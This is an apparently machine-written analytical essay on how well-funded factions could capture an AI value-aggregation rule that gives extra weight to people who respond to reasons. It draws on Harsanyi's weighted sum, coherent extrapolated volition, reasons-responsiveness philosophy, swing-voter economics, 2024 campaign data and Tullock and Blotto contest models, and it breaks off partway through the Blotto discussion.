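# How rival factions could capture a value-aggregation rule that gives extra weight to people who respond to reasons

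## What does it mean to give more weight to people who respond to reasons?

A value-aggregation rule combines what many people want, or think is right, into one result that a group or a machine can act on. The simplest rules count everyone equally. Another kind would give more weight to people who change their minds when offered a good reason. This idea has some appeal for anyone choosing goals for a very powerful AI, where a mistake could be hard to undo. But factions, meaning organised groups that try to change people's views to get the result they want, would have reason to target the people whose views count most. A faction has captured the rule if its money, staff and AI systems end up deciding the result, whatever the merits of its case and whatever people thought beforehand.

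Nobody appears to have published a proposal for exactly this rule, but its parts exist in social choice theory, the philosophy of moral responsibility and writing on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want). Combining them requires inference, and most of the problems come from the combination.

### Combining many people's values

The economist John Harsanyi supplied the standard formula in 1955. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which criticises the whole approach, sets out his argument in the form alignment researchers use. Suppose each person's preferences obey the usual axioms of expected-utility theory, so that a utility function Uᵢ(x) can represent how much person i likes outcome x. Suppose the AI's preferences obey the axioms too, and that whenever everybody prefers one outcome to another, the AI does as well. Then, provided people also share the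 same beliefs, the AI's utility function has to be a weighted sum:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem requires the weights to stay fixed whatever the outcome, but it doesn't specify their sizes. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal. He reasoned that a risk-neutral person behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing who they will turn out to be, should treat every identity as equally likely and so weigh everyone the same. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reaches equality by rescaling each person's values so that each person adds between 0 and 1 to the total, and compares this to "one person, one vote".

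*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* defends unequal weights for the people who rate an AI's answers for harmfulness. If most raters are insensitive to some form of discrimination, averaging their ratings will almost certainly produce a harmful system. A designer might instead pick the raters whom the harm affects most directly or, where disagreement is sharp, put all the weight on whoever objects most strongly. One justification is moral, that those people have a prior claim. Another is epistemic, that people who suffer a harm tend to know more about it. Only the epistemic justification also applies to people who respond to reasons.

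### Coherent extrapolated volition and whose views count

The best-known proposal for turning humanity's values into an AI's goal is coherent extrapolated volition, from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The AI would do what humanity would choose if we knew more, thought faster, and were "more the people we wished we were". Extrapolation means working out what people would choose under those conditions and using it in place of what they want now. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it has a diamond in it. The diamond is in box B, so anyone trying to help Fred should give him box B. "Coherent" means that the AI acts only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree. One aim was to give people alive today no motive to fight over the AI's starting rules.

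How much does each person count? Yudkowsky starts from all of humankind and insists that the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. But his coherence is more than a headcount. It goes up as more people agree, and it also goes up when they hold the wish with stronger emotion or "more settled philosophy", so that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might offset a weak, muddled one of 60%. (Before the paper was out he had already demoted these rules to optional extras, which gives some idea of how unfinished the question was.)

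A later outline, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, extrapolates all living people "with equal weight", largely because that is the easiest rule for everyone to agree on. But people who contributed to the project also get an up-or-down vote on the outcome, in proportion to what they contributed. If they reject it, a fallback version leaves out the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's wishes if they held unchecked power. One reader commenting on the entry listed several rival schemes, including weight by present influence and equal weight for everyone who has ever lived, and doubted that any stood out enough to end the argument. Giving extra weight to people who respond to reasons would be another such scheme. The same reader pointed out that equal weights would massively cut the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved,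 so they seem poorly suited to avoiding conflict.

### Receptivity and reactivity

Philosophers developed the notion of reasons-responsiveness to explain when someone is morally responsible for an action. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer and Ravizza (1998) hold that a person is responsible for an action only if it comes from a process of deciding that is the person's own and responds to reasons. They divide responsiveness into receptivity, which is recognising reasons, and reactivity, which is choosing in accordance with the reasons one recognises. They require much more receptivity than reactivity.

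*Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) adapts a case from the book that shows why the standard for receptivity is higher. Eric sees that a price of $1,000 is a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket. If he would fail to see $1,001 or $5,000 as a reason, he has not really grasped what is wrong with $1,000. Receptivity therefore requires an understandable pattern of recognizing reasons across many situations. Reactivity requires only one possible situation in which the person, deciding in the same way, sees a sufficient reason to act differently and does so.

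That gives only a threshold, but a weight requires degrees, which Coates and Swenson supply. In their example, Marcia, who is depressed, breaks a promise to collect a friend from the airport, and Thomas breaks the same promise because a favourite film is on. Both would have gone out for a million dollars or to escape a fire, so both pass the threshold. But a person is less reactive the more their circumstances would have to change before they acted on a sufficient reason. Thomas would presumably have needed much less than a fire, so Marcia is less reactive and therefore less to blame. Receptivity also comes in degrees, and young adolescents have less of it than most adults.

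All of this concerns actions and blame. None of these philosophers extends it to people's views, and then to their say in an AI's goals. For that purpose, reasons-responsiveness can mean the disposition to change one's view when given good reasons to and, as is easy to forget, to keep it when the reasons for changing it are bad.

A case from Todd and Tognazzini's *A Problem for Guidance Control* (2008) raises a problem for giving each person a single score. Tony recognises that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but he cannot see that *your* pain is a reason not to slap you. His general pattern of recognising reasons is good enough to pass the threshold, yet blaming him for slapping you seems unfair. Todd and Tognazzini find it attractive to reply that nobody could see a reason in one case and miss the same type of reason in another, but they point out that someone might still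 be blind to a whole type of reason. If a rule gave Tony a weight based on questions about many subjects, he would get a high score, which would then apply even to the one question where he cannot see the relevant reason. Separate weights for separate subjects would help, but they would require much more testing.

### The case for and against

The argument for the weighting is that responsive people's views are better evidence. A view that someone would hold whatever they heard is poor evidence about the question, even if it happens to be right, whereas a view that a good objection would have changed has at least survived the objections its holder has met. If people can be mistaken about values, and the aggregate is supposed to be right, responsive views should count for more. The weighting could also serve as a crude substitute for extrapolation. If no one can yet reliably predict what people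 would think after hearing more arguments, one might rely on those who already respond to the arguments they hear.

Something close to this has been tried. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, used a chatbot to interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about what mattered to them in three deliberately divisive situations, one of them a request for advice about abortion. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser for a given situation, and the values judged wiser ranked highest. Often these came from people with relevant experience, such as women who had themselves sought advice about abortion, though no one had named them as experts beforehand. Some 89% of participants thought the result fair even if their own value had not ranked highest. So people will accept a process that does not treat every stated value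 alike. But the method ranks values and gives no one a personal score, which makes it much easier to accept. The trial also did not train a model, so no faction had much to gain by gaming it. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that a good alignment target should be hard for a resourceful third party to influence, and they criticize the usual method of training on human ratings because an outsider could bribe the raters or influence the political climate around them.

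The simplest argument against giving some people more weight is that people have equal standing. Yudkowsky considered a version of the proposal in 2004, when a correspondent asked whether some rare, wiser group might have a better vision than humanity as a whole. He replied that weighting people's volitions by wisdom and kindness "smacks of disenfranchisement". He argued that somebody would have to decide who is wise, that leaving this to people who think themselves wise is foolish, and that programmers who write in their own criteria are taking over the world by proxy. He added that if our best people are not good enough, we would have to extrapolate them further, and then we might as well extrapolate everyone. He does allow that a majority of extrapolated volitions could choose such a weighting.

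Replacing "wise" with "responsive to reasons" changes very little of this, and Marcia's case arguably makes the problem worse. Coates and Swenson describe her low reactivity to explain why she deserves less blame, but a rule that gives more weight to responsive people could reduce her say over the future because of the same illness.

A defender can reply, with some justification, that the rule weighs Marcia's judgement and leaves her interests alone. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* separates preferences about one's own welfare from judgements about what is good overall. Unequal weights are much less offensive for judgements, where they mean trusting some people more than others, than for welfare, where they would mean that some people's suffering matters less. But the reply works only if the rule can separate the two, and I doubt anyone's opinion about what a powerful AI should do divides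 cleanly that way.

### The rule as a formula

Take one contested question and one faction, A, with a position on it. Let xᵢ be person i's support for that position, from 0 (against) to 1 (fully in favour), and let wᵢ be the person's responsiveness weight, which rises with how responsive to reasons they measure. The aggregate is the weighted average:

A = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Dividing by the total weight keeps the result between 0 and 1. If all the weights are equal, the result is an ordinary mean. A weighted average also avoids cyclical group preferences, because it gives each option a single number. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024) notes that naive ways of combining preferences can produce such cycles, in which a group ranks a first option above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first.

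The formula also gives the effect of changing one person's mind. If person i's support rises by d, the aggregate rises by wᵢd / Σ wᵢ, so moving a person with weight 5 changes the aggregate five times as much as moving a person with weight 1 by the same distance.

### Responsiveness is not persuadability

The weight depends on *measured* responsiveness. The obvious test, giving people arguments and seeing who changes their mind, measures persuadability, which is how far a person's view moves per unit of persuasion effort, whether or not the arguments are any good. The difference between persuadability and responsiveness to reasons also matters for extrapolation. LessWrong's *normative extrapolated volition* distinguishes "valid arguments" from "arguments that merely change our minds", with the extreme example of a pattern of rotating spirals that hacks the brain of anyone who looks at it.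 Someone who changed their view after watching the spirals would be highly persuadable but would not have responded to a reason.

The obvious test of whether people respond to reasons is to count how often they change their minds after hearing an argument, but this can favour gullible people. In an invented example, Ana and Ben each hear ten good arguments and ten bad ones. Ana changes her mind for eight of the good ones and one of the bad, and Ben for nine of the good and eight of the bad. Ben scores 17 and Ana 9, so Ben gets more weight because he accepts nearly every argument he hears. Leaving out the bad arguments does not fix this, because Ben would still score higher, by nine to eight. The test has to include bad arguments and penalise people for falling for them. Subtracting the bad changes from the good ones gives Ana 7 and Ben 1.

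Even this improved test misjudges Carla, who considered all ten good arguments years ago and based her view on them. Nothing in the test changes her mind, so she scores zero, the same as a dogmatist who has never listened to anybody. To tell them apart, a tester would need to know how Carla formed her view or test her on a subject she has not yet thought about.

Eric's ticket suggests a better design, in which the tester varies the strength of a reason and checks whether the person's response changes with it. But the tester must already know which reasons are strong, and on a contested question of value the factions disagree about that. The tester could instead use questions with known answers, such as arithmetic or settled science. Then Tony's problem returns, since someone can reason well about those and still ignore reasons on the contested question.

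### One hundred people

In a small example, again with invented numbers, 100 people each either support faction A's position (xᵢ = 1) or do not (xᵢ = 0). Eighty are settled, meaning that no argument anyone is likely to offer will change their minds, and each has weight 1. Of these eighty, 32 support A and 48 do not. The other twenty are open, and each has weight 5 because they changed their minds often enough in testing.

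The settled people hold 80 of the 180 units of weight and the open people hold the other 100, so the open people are 20% of the population but have about 56% of the weight. That 56% is the contestable share, the fraction of total weight held by people whose views persuasion can move. If k of the open people support A, the aggregate is (32 + 5k) / 180, compared with (32 + k) / 100 under equal weights. Each open person a faction wins over shifts the result by about 2.8 percentage points, compared with one point under equal weights.

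The example doesn't specify what kind of test the twenty passed. If they resemble Ana, a faction with a weak case will mostly waste its money on them. But almost any argument will persuade them if they resemble Ben, so the faction that can deliver the most arguments has the advantage.

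## What does the contest for swing voters predict?

The twenty open people in the example hold more than half of the weight, and they are the only people a faction can win over. Election campaigns face a similar situation, since most voters will not change sides but a few might. Economists have a well-developed theory of how parties respond. Applying it to factions takes some inference, and the comparison fails in several places.

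### Why parties court near-indifferent voters

The standard account is Lindbeck and Weibull's *Balanced-budget redistribution as the outcome of political competition* (1987). Two parties compete by promising transfers to groups of voters, such as people with the same income or family size, and other people's taxes pay for every transfer. Voters care about money, ideology and the candidates' personalities. The parties know how much each voter values money but can only guess at the rest. They therefore treat each voter as having some probability of supporting them, which a more generous promise raises. This is why the model is called probabilistic voting. Each party wants the largest expected margin over the other.

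Suppose two groups each have 1,000 voters, and a party promises $100 per voter, which is enough to outweigh a slight preference for the other party but not a strong one. In the first group, 80 people lean slightly toward the other party. In the second, only 10 do, because nearly everyone there is firmly loyal to one party. The promise costs $100,000 in either group, but it wins 80 votes in the first and 10 in the second.

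A party that treated the two groups equally could therefore gain by moving money to the first. It should keep moving money until the last dollar buys the same expected number of votes everywhere. If the members of each group are alike, this means that for every group

v′(c) × f(b) = λ

Here c is what a member of the group has to spend, and v′(c) is the extra welfare they would get from one more dollar. The group's average lean toward one party is b, and f(b) measures how likely a member is to be close enough to indifference to switch. The number λ is the same for all groups, so where f(b) is high, v′(c) has to be low. Because an extra dollar matters less to people who already have more, v′(c) is low only if the group has already received a lot.

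If groups value money alike and differ only in how strongly they lean toward a party, both parties give the most to the groups with the weakest leanings. If poor voters lean toward one party and rich voters toward the other, both parties favour people in the middle so much that middle earners end up with the highest net income.

Both parties face the same calculation, so in equilibrium they make identical promises. The promises cancel out, and each party can expect the votes it would have got if neither had promised anything. This depends on the parties being somewhat uncertain about voters. In one example, Lindbeck and Weibull remove the uncertainty, along with any party loyalty, and let the parties make a separate promise to each voter. Whatever one party promises, the other can offer one voter a little less, share the difference among the rest and win every vote but one. The first party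 can then do the same, so there is no equilibrium.

### When parties favour their core supporters

Parties sometimes favour their core supporters over swing voters. In *The determinants of success of special interests in redistributive politics* (1996), the economists Avinash Dixit and John Londregan let parties differ in how well they can deliver favours. If both parties can deliver equally well to any group, they still court swing voters. But if each is better at delivering to its own supporters, each may favour its core, an outcome known as machine politics. For instance, a party with an office in every street of a loyal district knows who there needs a job, but might waste much of the same money elsewhere. In a 1994 working paper with the same title, Dixit and Londregan add that a machine may sometimes do better by taxing its core and using the proceeds to win over other voters.

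Persuasion probably has the same two sides. A faction can easily reach its sympathisers, who already read its newsletters and trust its speakers, while strangers may ignore it.

An average also gives a faction more reason to work on its own side than an election does. A candidate gains nothing when a loyal voter becomes more enthusiastic, except perhaps a better chance that the person turns out. But if the rule records degrees of support, moving a sympathiser from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the aggregate exactly as much as moving an opponent of the same weight from 0.1 to 0.3. Being near the middle has no special importance. Near-indifferent voters matter in elections because a small change in what they think can flip a whole ballot, and an average of degrees has no ballot to flip. A faction should look for people who will move, wherever they start, and some of them will be its own half-hearted supporters.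 (If the rule records only yes or no, as in the hundred-person example, near-indifference matters again.)

### Campaigning under the Electoral College

American presidential elections are a good test of the theory, because campaigns leave a public record of where they go. Every state except Maine and Nebraska gives all its electoral votes to whoever wins the state, so a candidate who is sure to lose California gains no electoral votes by losing it more narrowly.

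Strömberg (2008), in *How the Electoral College Influences Campaigns and Policy*, worked out how candidates should divide their resources among the states to maximise their chance of winning. Effort helps most in a state that is likely to have a close result and, at the same time, decide the national outcome with its electoral votes. It helps little in a state that would be close only in a national landslide, or in a big state with a safe lead. Ma and McLaren (2018), in *A Swing-State Theorem, with Evidence*, summarise the result as each party spending in proportion to how much a small shift in a state's opinion would change its chance of winning nationally.

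Strömberg then compared the model's allocation with candidates' actual visits and found a correlation of 0.9 in both 2000 and 2004. He used polls from mid-September and counted a running mate's visit as half, according to a passage from the manuscript that Taylor quotes in *Against the Electoral College III*. George W. Bush's seven visits to Florida in 2000 and Dick Cheney's six therefore counted as ten.

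Some of that agreement is weak evidence, since any sensible model would predict few visits to states where one party is far ahead. States also gain and lose attention as their politics change, which is stronger evidence. Strömberg (2024) reports in *The Electoral College* that California and New York received the most visits in 1976, 12% and 10% of the total, but none in 2020. Over the same period, inequality in visits per voter more than doubled. He attributes this mainly to red states becoming redder and blue states bluer, and partly to better polling, which lets campaigns identify early which states they can ignore.

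*Presidential campaign events in 2024* (Otis, 2024) uses FairVote's tracker to count 261 events between the party conventions and Election Day. Candidates held 94% of them in seven states and never visited 32 others. The seven states have a little under 20% of the country's population, according to *Almost All (94%) of 2024 Presidential Campaign was Concentrated on 7 States*, a page from National Popular Vote, a group that wants to change the system. In 2008, candidates held a similar share of events in 14 states.

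Advertising followed the same pattern. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that about $2.6 billion had been spent on general election advertising by the start of November, almost 80% of it in the seven states. Their share rose as the vote approached. According to TV Technology's *Political TV Ad Spending Spikes in Swing States*, they received 74% of ad spending before Joe Biden left the race in July, 79% from then until early October, and 88% of what campaigns had booked for later.

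### How much more a swing-state voter counts

Visits and advertisements show where campaigns spend their effort, but not whether the voters they target get more of what they want. Ma and McLaren examined this question in trade policy. They begin with Florida's tomato growers, who faced a surge of cheap Mexican tomatoes after the North American Free Trade Agreement came into force. In October 1996, a month before an election in which Florida was competitive, the Clinton administration got Mexico to accept a minimum price. One official explained that "Florida has 25 electoral votes, and Mexico doesn't."

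To measure the effect across many industries, Ma and McLaren assume that the government sets tariffs to maximise a weighted total of everyone's welfare. People in swing states count fully, and everyone else counts at some unknown fraction. A tariff helps the states that make a product and raises its price for consumers everywhere, so it is possible to calculate how a slightly higher tariff would affect each set of states. Suppose it would bring swing states $77 million and cost the others $100 million. If the government is content to leave the tariff where it is, the gain and the loss must balance in its eyes, so it must value a dollar in the other states at 77 cents. (The dollar figures are invented, to show how the method works.)

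They applied this to US tariffs from the 1990s. Their main definition of a swing state was one where the two parties finished within five percentage points of each other in the presidential vote. Two ways of calculating the fraction gave medians of 0.76 and 0.78, so they settled on 77%. The published version of the paper (Ma, McLaren and Chalak, 2026) gives a higher figure of 82%, which means a swing-state voter counts for about 1.2 times as much as a voter in another state.

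That is a noticeable bias, but much milder than the campaign figures might suggest. The estimates from the working paper's basic regressions range from about 0.2 to 0.78, and four of the checks for measurement error gave fractions above 1, which would mean a bias against swing states. Ma and McLaren do reject the simplest version of their model, in which politicians ignore everyone outside the swing states. Under one definition of a swing state, that version implies tariffs of 184% on tyres and 180% on coal, when the real ones were no higher than 3.5%.

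One reason policy is only moderately biased, despite such concentrated campaigning, is that presidents share power. Strömberg points out that Congress mainly decides where federal money goes, and studies disagree about whether battleground states get more of it. The evidence is clearer where presidents have more direct control, as with disaster declarations and trade. If an AI took its goals straight from an aggregate, nothing would check it as Congress checks the president unless the designers added such a check.

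### Weight and movability together

Swing voters and responsive people are both valuable to a faction because they are more likely to change their minds. The largest difference is that a swing voter has one ordinary vote, while this rule gives a responsive person extra weight. If person i has weight wᵢ and persuadability rᵢ, a unit of effort spent on them shifts the aggregate in proportion to wᵢ × rᵢ. A faction should spread its effort until that product is equal for everyone it is still trying to persuade, much as parties in Lindbeck and Weibull's model equalise expected votes per dollar.

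We can check whether campaigners respond to the product by treating each state as one person whose weight is its electoral votes. States then differ in both weight and likelihood of changing sides. The event counts and electoral votes below are National Popular Vote's figures for 2024, and the last column is calculated from them.

| State | Electoral votes | Campaign events | Events per electoral vote |
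|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 19 | 62 | 3.3 |
| North Carolina | 16 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Michigan | 15 | 45 | 3.0 |
| Wisconsin | 10 | 37 | 3.7 |
| Arizona, Georgia and Nevada | 33 | 62 | 1.9 |
| All other states and Washington, D.C. | 445 | 16 | 0.04 |

Having many electoral votes was not enough to attract candidates' visits. California has 54, more than any other state, but it drew almost no visits because it reliably votes for one party. Small states are in the same position, even though they have more electoral votes than their populations would justify. Strömberg calculates that visits would be about as unequal if each state's electoral votes were proportional to its number of voters.

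Among the states that could go either way, though, the campaigns did put more effort into those with more weight. Advertising spending also shows this. From late July the two sides spent $494.3 million in Pennsylvania and about $105 million in Nevada, which has six electoral votes, according to Fox Business' *Harris campaign and allies spent more than $1.4B on political ads*. This fits multiplying weight by movability, but it is only rough support, because there are just seven states and they also differ in how close they were and in what advertising costs there.

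A responsiveness rule gives people extra weight for changing their minds in a test, so people with more weight also tend to be easier to sway. The Electoral College has no such link between how many electoral votes a state has and how close its race is. The state with the most electoral votes is safe for one party, as are many of those with the fewest. The link would exist if the country gave extra electoral votes to any state that looked close in the polls.

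A test that picked out people like Ana would weaken this link, since a faction with a weak case could rarely persuade them. Swing states have no such protection, because a candidate with a weak case can still buy advertisements there.

### Averages and thresholds

In an election, unlike a weighted average, a faction wins outright once it passes a threshold. Suppose that in the same group of a hundred people, faction A's position wins if it holds more than half of the weight. A's 32 settled supporters bring 32 units and each open person brings 5, so A loses with eleven open people (87 units out of 180) and wins with twelve (92 units). Once A has the twelfth, winning over a thirteenth doesn't change the outcome. Under the weighted average, each open person adds the same 2.8 percentage points, however many A has already won over.

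When the rule takes an average, a faction with 10% support gains as much from one more convert as a faction with 50%, so there is no equivalent of the safe states that both campaigns ignore. Tricking a few people also shifts an average only slightly, whereas a few votes can decide an election. Strömberg estimates that a margin of a thousand votes or fewer is about 40 times more likely to decide an election under the Electoral College than under a national popular vote, and he thinks this makes interference more tempting.

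The threshold has less effect on which voters campaigners court, at least within a single electorate. Lindbeck and Weibull compare parties that want the biggest margin with parties that only want to win. To a party that only wants to win, an extra vote matters only if everyone else's votes tie. When the two parties are equally popular, both kinds of party face essentially the same conditions, so they favour the same voters. When one party is ahead, parties that only want to win shift toward the leading party's supporters, because the other votes are more likely to tie when one of those supporters is left out of the count.

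The state-by-state rule produces figures like 94%. Strömberg predicts that candidates would still chase swing voters under a national vote, but would spread their visits far more evenly because swing voters live everywhere. A rule that averages across individuals has no states, so the Electoral College figures probably exaggerate how narrowly factions would focus their efforts. But very unequal weights could restore much of that concentration, with factions targeting a small group of people instead of seven states.

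A threshold can also return depending on how the average is used. If the aggregate sets a quantity, such as how much an AI should spend on some goal, small changes in opinion have small effects. But if an AI has to choose between two actions and picks the one with the higher score, as it would if it maximised Harsanyi's weighted sum, a tiny shift near a tie reverses the decision. Factions then face a situation like Florida in 2000, when 537 votes settled the presidency.

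### Favours and reasons

Swing voters in Lindbeck and Weibull's model have fixed tastes, and parties win them over with money. Dixit and Londregan's voters also weigh party loyalty against what they receive, and the Florida growers got a price floor. None of these people responded to a reason in the relevant sense, and a test of reasons-responsiveness ought to ignore favours. Such a test seems to rule out much of what parties do to win swing voters.

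It would, if the rule could detect why people hold the views they report. But the test and the recording of views are separate steps. Someone can earn a weight of 5 by reasoning carefully about a set of test questions, then support faction A because it has promised their town a factory, and the formula still multiplies that view by 5. Threats would work in the same way, and parties in some countries do use violence against swing voters. The two kinds of contest also feel very different to the people being courted. Swing voters in the theory end up with more money, while people with high responsiveness weights might get little except many arguments.

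Lindbeck and Weibull's parties also differ from factions in how they pay. Both parties promise transfers out of the same public budget, so neither has more to offer, which is partly why their promises match and cancel. Factions would pay for persuasion themselves, and some have far more to spend than others. The bigger spender can still lose, as Democrats did in 2024, when they and their allies spent $1.6 billion on presidential advertising and Republicans spent $956 million, by New Hampshire Public Radio's count. But Democrats might have lost by more without the advertisements. A candidate who narrowly loses gets nothing for the votes the money won, whereas under a weighted average all the votes a faction won would still move the result.

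## Does the weighting multiply the advantage of the better-resourced faction?

The weighting often multiplies the richer faction's advantage, although it doesn't help that faction win a larger fraction of the people who are open to persuasion. In the standard economic models of a contest, a faction with three-quarters of the money wins three-quarters of the weight that is open to persuasion, or somewhat more, however that weight is divided among people. Giving open people extra weight increases the total weight the factions are competing for, so winning the same share moves the aggregate further.

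The contest models come from economics. Applying them to the hundred people is a new inference, and the numbers in the arithmetic are invented, as before.

### One faction that reaches everyone

Imagine first that faction A has no rival. It spends one unit of effort on every person, and person i's support rises by sᵢ, which is that person's persuadability. (Someone who already supports A completely has an s of zero, since they have nowhere to go.) With equal weights, the aggregate rises by the ordinary mean of s. With responsiveness weights, it rises by Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ. Dividing the second by the first gives the factor by which weighting scales A's effect:

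factor = 1 + Cov(w, s) / (mean w × mean s)

Cov(w, s) is the covariance, the mean of the products wᵢsᵢ minus the product of the two means. It is positive if people with more weight tend to be easier to persuade. If weight and persuadability are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the factor is 1. Even very unequal weights would then make no difference to a faction that reaches everyone equally.

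Suppose the eighty settled people in the hundred-person example do move a little, with s = 0.1, and the twenty open people have s = 0.5. The mean of s is 0.18, so with equal weights A's campaign raises the aggregate by 18 points. If the open people instead get a weight of 5 and the settled people a weight of 1, the mean weight is 1.8 and the mean of weight times s is 0.58. The campaign then raises the aggregate by 32.2 points (0.58/1.8 = 0.322), which is 1.79 times as much.

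The factor can also fall below 1. If the twenty people with weight 5 are harder to persuade, with s = 0.05, and everyone else has s = 0.2, the same campaign yields 17 points with equal weights and 11.7 with unequal ones. The factor is then 0.69, so the weighting reduces A's effect on the aggregate. Whether heavily weighted people are easier or harder to persuade is an empirical question, and the answer could depend a lot on how the test works.

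The factor could also depend on the quality of the arguments, which is the best case for the rule. Suppose the test works so well that the twenty people with weight 5 are all like Ana, who rarely fell for a bad argument in the earlier example, and the other eighty are like Ben, who accepted nearly everything. For a faction with good arguments, s is 0.8 for the Anas and 0.9 for the Bens, so the factor is 0.96. For a faction with bad arguments, s is 0.1 for the Anas and 0.8 for the Bens, so the factor is 0.62. The weighting reduces the first faction's effect by 4% and the second's by 38%. But if the test mistakenly gave the extra weight to twenty Bens in a population of Anas, the factor for the faction with bad arguments would be 2.04, so the weighting would roughly double its effect.

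Diminishing returns reduce the factor if open people run out of room to move. Suppose everyone starts with no support for A, and each unit of effort closes half of the remaining gap for an open person and a tenth of it for a settled one. After one unit each, the factor is 1.79 as before. After three it is 1.55, and after ten it is only 1.17, because by then the open people almost all agree with A and the settled people are catching up. A lone faction therefore gets the most help from the weighting when it runs a short campaign. (If extra effort lost its force at the same rate for everybody, the factor would stay at 1.79.)

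A rival with equal resources and equally persuasive arguments would cancel A's campaign, leaving nothing for the weighting to multiply. If A has three units of resources per person and the rival has one, two units' worth of movement remains, ignoring diminishing returns, and the weighting multiplies it by the full factor.

### One faction that reaches only the open people

A faction that knows who the open people are can save much of its effort by targeting them. If A spends one unit on each of the twenty and nothing on anyone else, the aggregate rises by 10 points with equal weights and by 27.8 points when open people have a weight of 5. The second rise is 2.78 times the first, which equals an open person's weight divided by the mean weight. This ratio is higher than 1.79 because none of A's effect comes from settled people, whose weight is below average.

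A saves a lot of effort by targeting only open people. Reaching all 100 people took 100 units of effort and moved the weighted aggregate by 32.2 points. The 20 units used on open people produced 27.8 of those points, and the 80 used on settled people produced 4.4. Targeting would help A even without the weights, because a unit of effort moves an open person five times as far as a settled one. With the weights, a unit used on an open person moves the aggregate 25 times as far as a unit used on a settled person.

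As returns diminish, A should eventually go back to persuading the settled people, but the weighting delays this. If each unit closes half the remaining gap, the first four units move an open person by 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. A first unit would move a settled person by 0.1. With equal weights, A should therefore turn to the settled people after three rounds. If open people have a weight of 5, the fifth round is still worthwhile but the sixth is not, so the twenty open people would face two more rounds of persuasion. The ratio of 2.78 doesn't change, because the effect of each round shrinks by the same proportion under both sets of weights.

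An equally rich rival protects the aggregate only if it can reach the same people. Suppose faction B also has twenty units but cannot tell who is open, and happens to spend them all on settled people. With equal weights, this pulls the aggregate back by 2 points and leaves A with a net gain of 8. With unequal weights, it pulls the aggregate back by 1.1 points and leaves A with a net gain of 26.7. Data about who will listen is therefore also a persuasion resource, and the weighting makes it more valuable.

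### Two factions in a proportional contest

Normally both factions will try to reach the people who matter most. *Game-Theory Models in the Allocation of Advertising Expenditures* (Friedman, 1958) uses game theory to study a similar problem, how companies should divide their advertising among areas and media. In the version relevant here, two rivals split fixed budgets among several prizes, and each wins a prize with a probability equal to its share of their combined spending on it.

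For a single person, if A spends x and B spends y, then

A's chance of winning the person = x / (x + y)

Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study how people compete for favours from governments. Each extra dollar helps, but less than the one before. The formula can also represent the degree of support a person ends up with, and the expected aggregate is the same on either reading.

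Duffy and Matros (2015), in *Stochastic asymmetric Blotto games*, extend Friedman's result to any number of players. In the only equilibrium, each player divides its budget among the prizes in proportion to their values, and its expected share of the total prize value equals its share of the combined budgets.

In a contest over people, a person's value to a faction is their weight. If one open person has weight 10 and another has weight 2, both factions spend five times as much on the first. To see why neither wants to change this, consider what A gains from spending slightly more on person i:

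gain per extra dollar = wᵢ × yᵢ / (xᵢ + yᵢ)²

A faction gains more by winning over a person with a larger weight wᵢ. But both factions have already spent more on that person, so an extra dollar changes the odds less. When both spend in proportion to weight, these two effects cancel exactly. An extra dollar then gains A the same amount whichever person it is spent on, so A can't do better by moving a dollar from one person to another.

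Now let A have three times B's resources, and make the settled people immovable again. A wins 75% of the open people's weight, whether they have weight 1, weight 5 or a mixture. The aggregate is then

aggregate = (1 − C) × m + C × r

where C is the contestable share, m is the settled people's average support for A (32 out of 80, or 0.4) and r is the fraction of the contestable weight that A wins. With equal weights, C is 20% and the aggregate is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.47. With weights of 5, C is 56% and the aggregate is 0.59. A's position goes from minority to majority support although the same number of people agree with it.

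Part of that 12.4-point rise occurs because the settled people mostly oppose A, and the weighting makes them count for less. If the two factions had equal resources, each would win half of the open people, and the weighting would still raise the aggregate from 0.42 to 0.46, a rise of 3.6 points. The other 8.9 points come from the weighting's effect on A's resource advantage. Having three times B's resources instead of the same amount gains A 5 points with equal weights and 13.9 points with weights of 5, or 2.78 times as much.

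The ratio can't exceed five, because the open people hold 20% of the total weight when everyone is weighted equally and can't hold more than all of it. They hold 71% at a weight of 10 and 83% at a weight of 20. Capping individual weights would lower the contestable share, and so would giving the extra weight to the settled people instead. If the eighty settled people had weight 5 and the twenty open people had weight 1, C would be under 5%, and having three times B's resources would gain A only 1.2 points.

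B's side doesn't need to be a single organisation. In a proportional contest only the total spent against A matters, so ten groups with a tenth of B's budget each would do as well as B if they divided their money the way B does.

Stronger diminishing returns reduce A's advantage. Dziubiński, Goyal and Zhou (2025), in *Interconnected Contests*, use a more general Tullock contest in which each side's spending has an exponent γ between 0 and 1:

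A's chance = xᵞ / (xᵞ + yᵞ)

At γ = 1 this is the ordinary proportional contest. With fixed budgets, factions would still spend in proportion to weight for any γ in this range, because the same cancellation applies. But at γ = ½, having three times the resources gives A only 63% of the contestable weight instead of 75%, and the aggregate is 0.45 with equal weights and 0.53 with weights of 5. As γ approaches zero, A's share falls toward half and its extra money becomes useless under either rule. Until γ reaches zero, the weighting still multiplies A's advantage from the money by 2.78.

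### When the higher spender wins each person

Some people may be impressed only by whichever side makes the bigger effort, so if A spends more than B on one of them, A is certain to win that person. The same rule applies in the Colonel Blotto game, which Émile Borel first described in 1921. Two commanders divide their troops among battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it.

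This contest is much harder to solve than the proportional one because a predictable plan is easy to beat. Say A has 60 units and B has 20. If A openly puts three units on each of the twenty open people, B can ignore fourteen of them and put slightly more than three on each of the other six. B then wins 30% of the open people with a quarter of the combined resources. So both factions should vary their spending at random.

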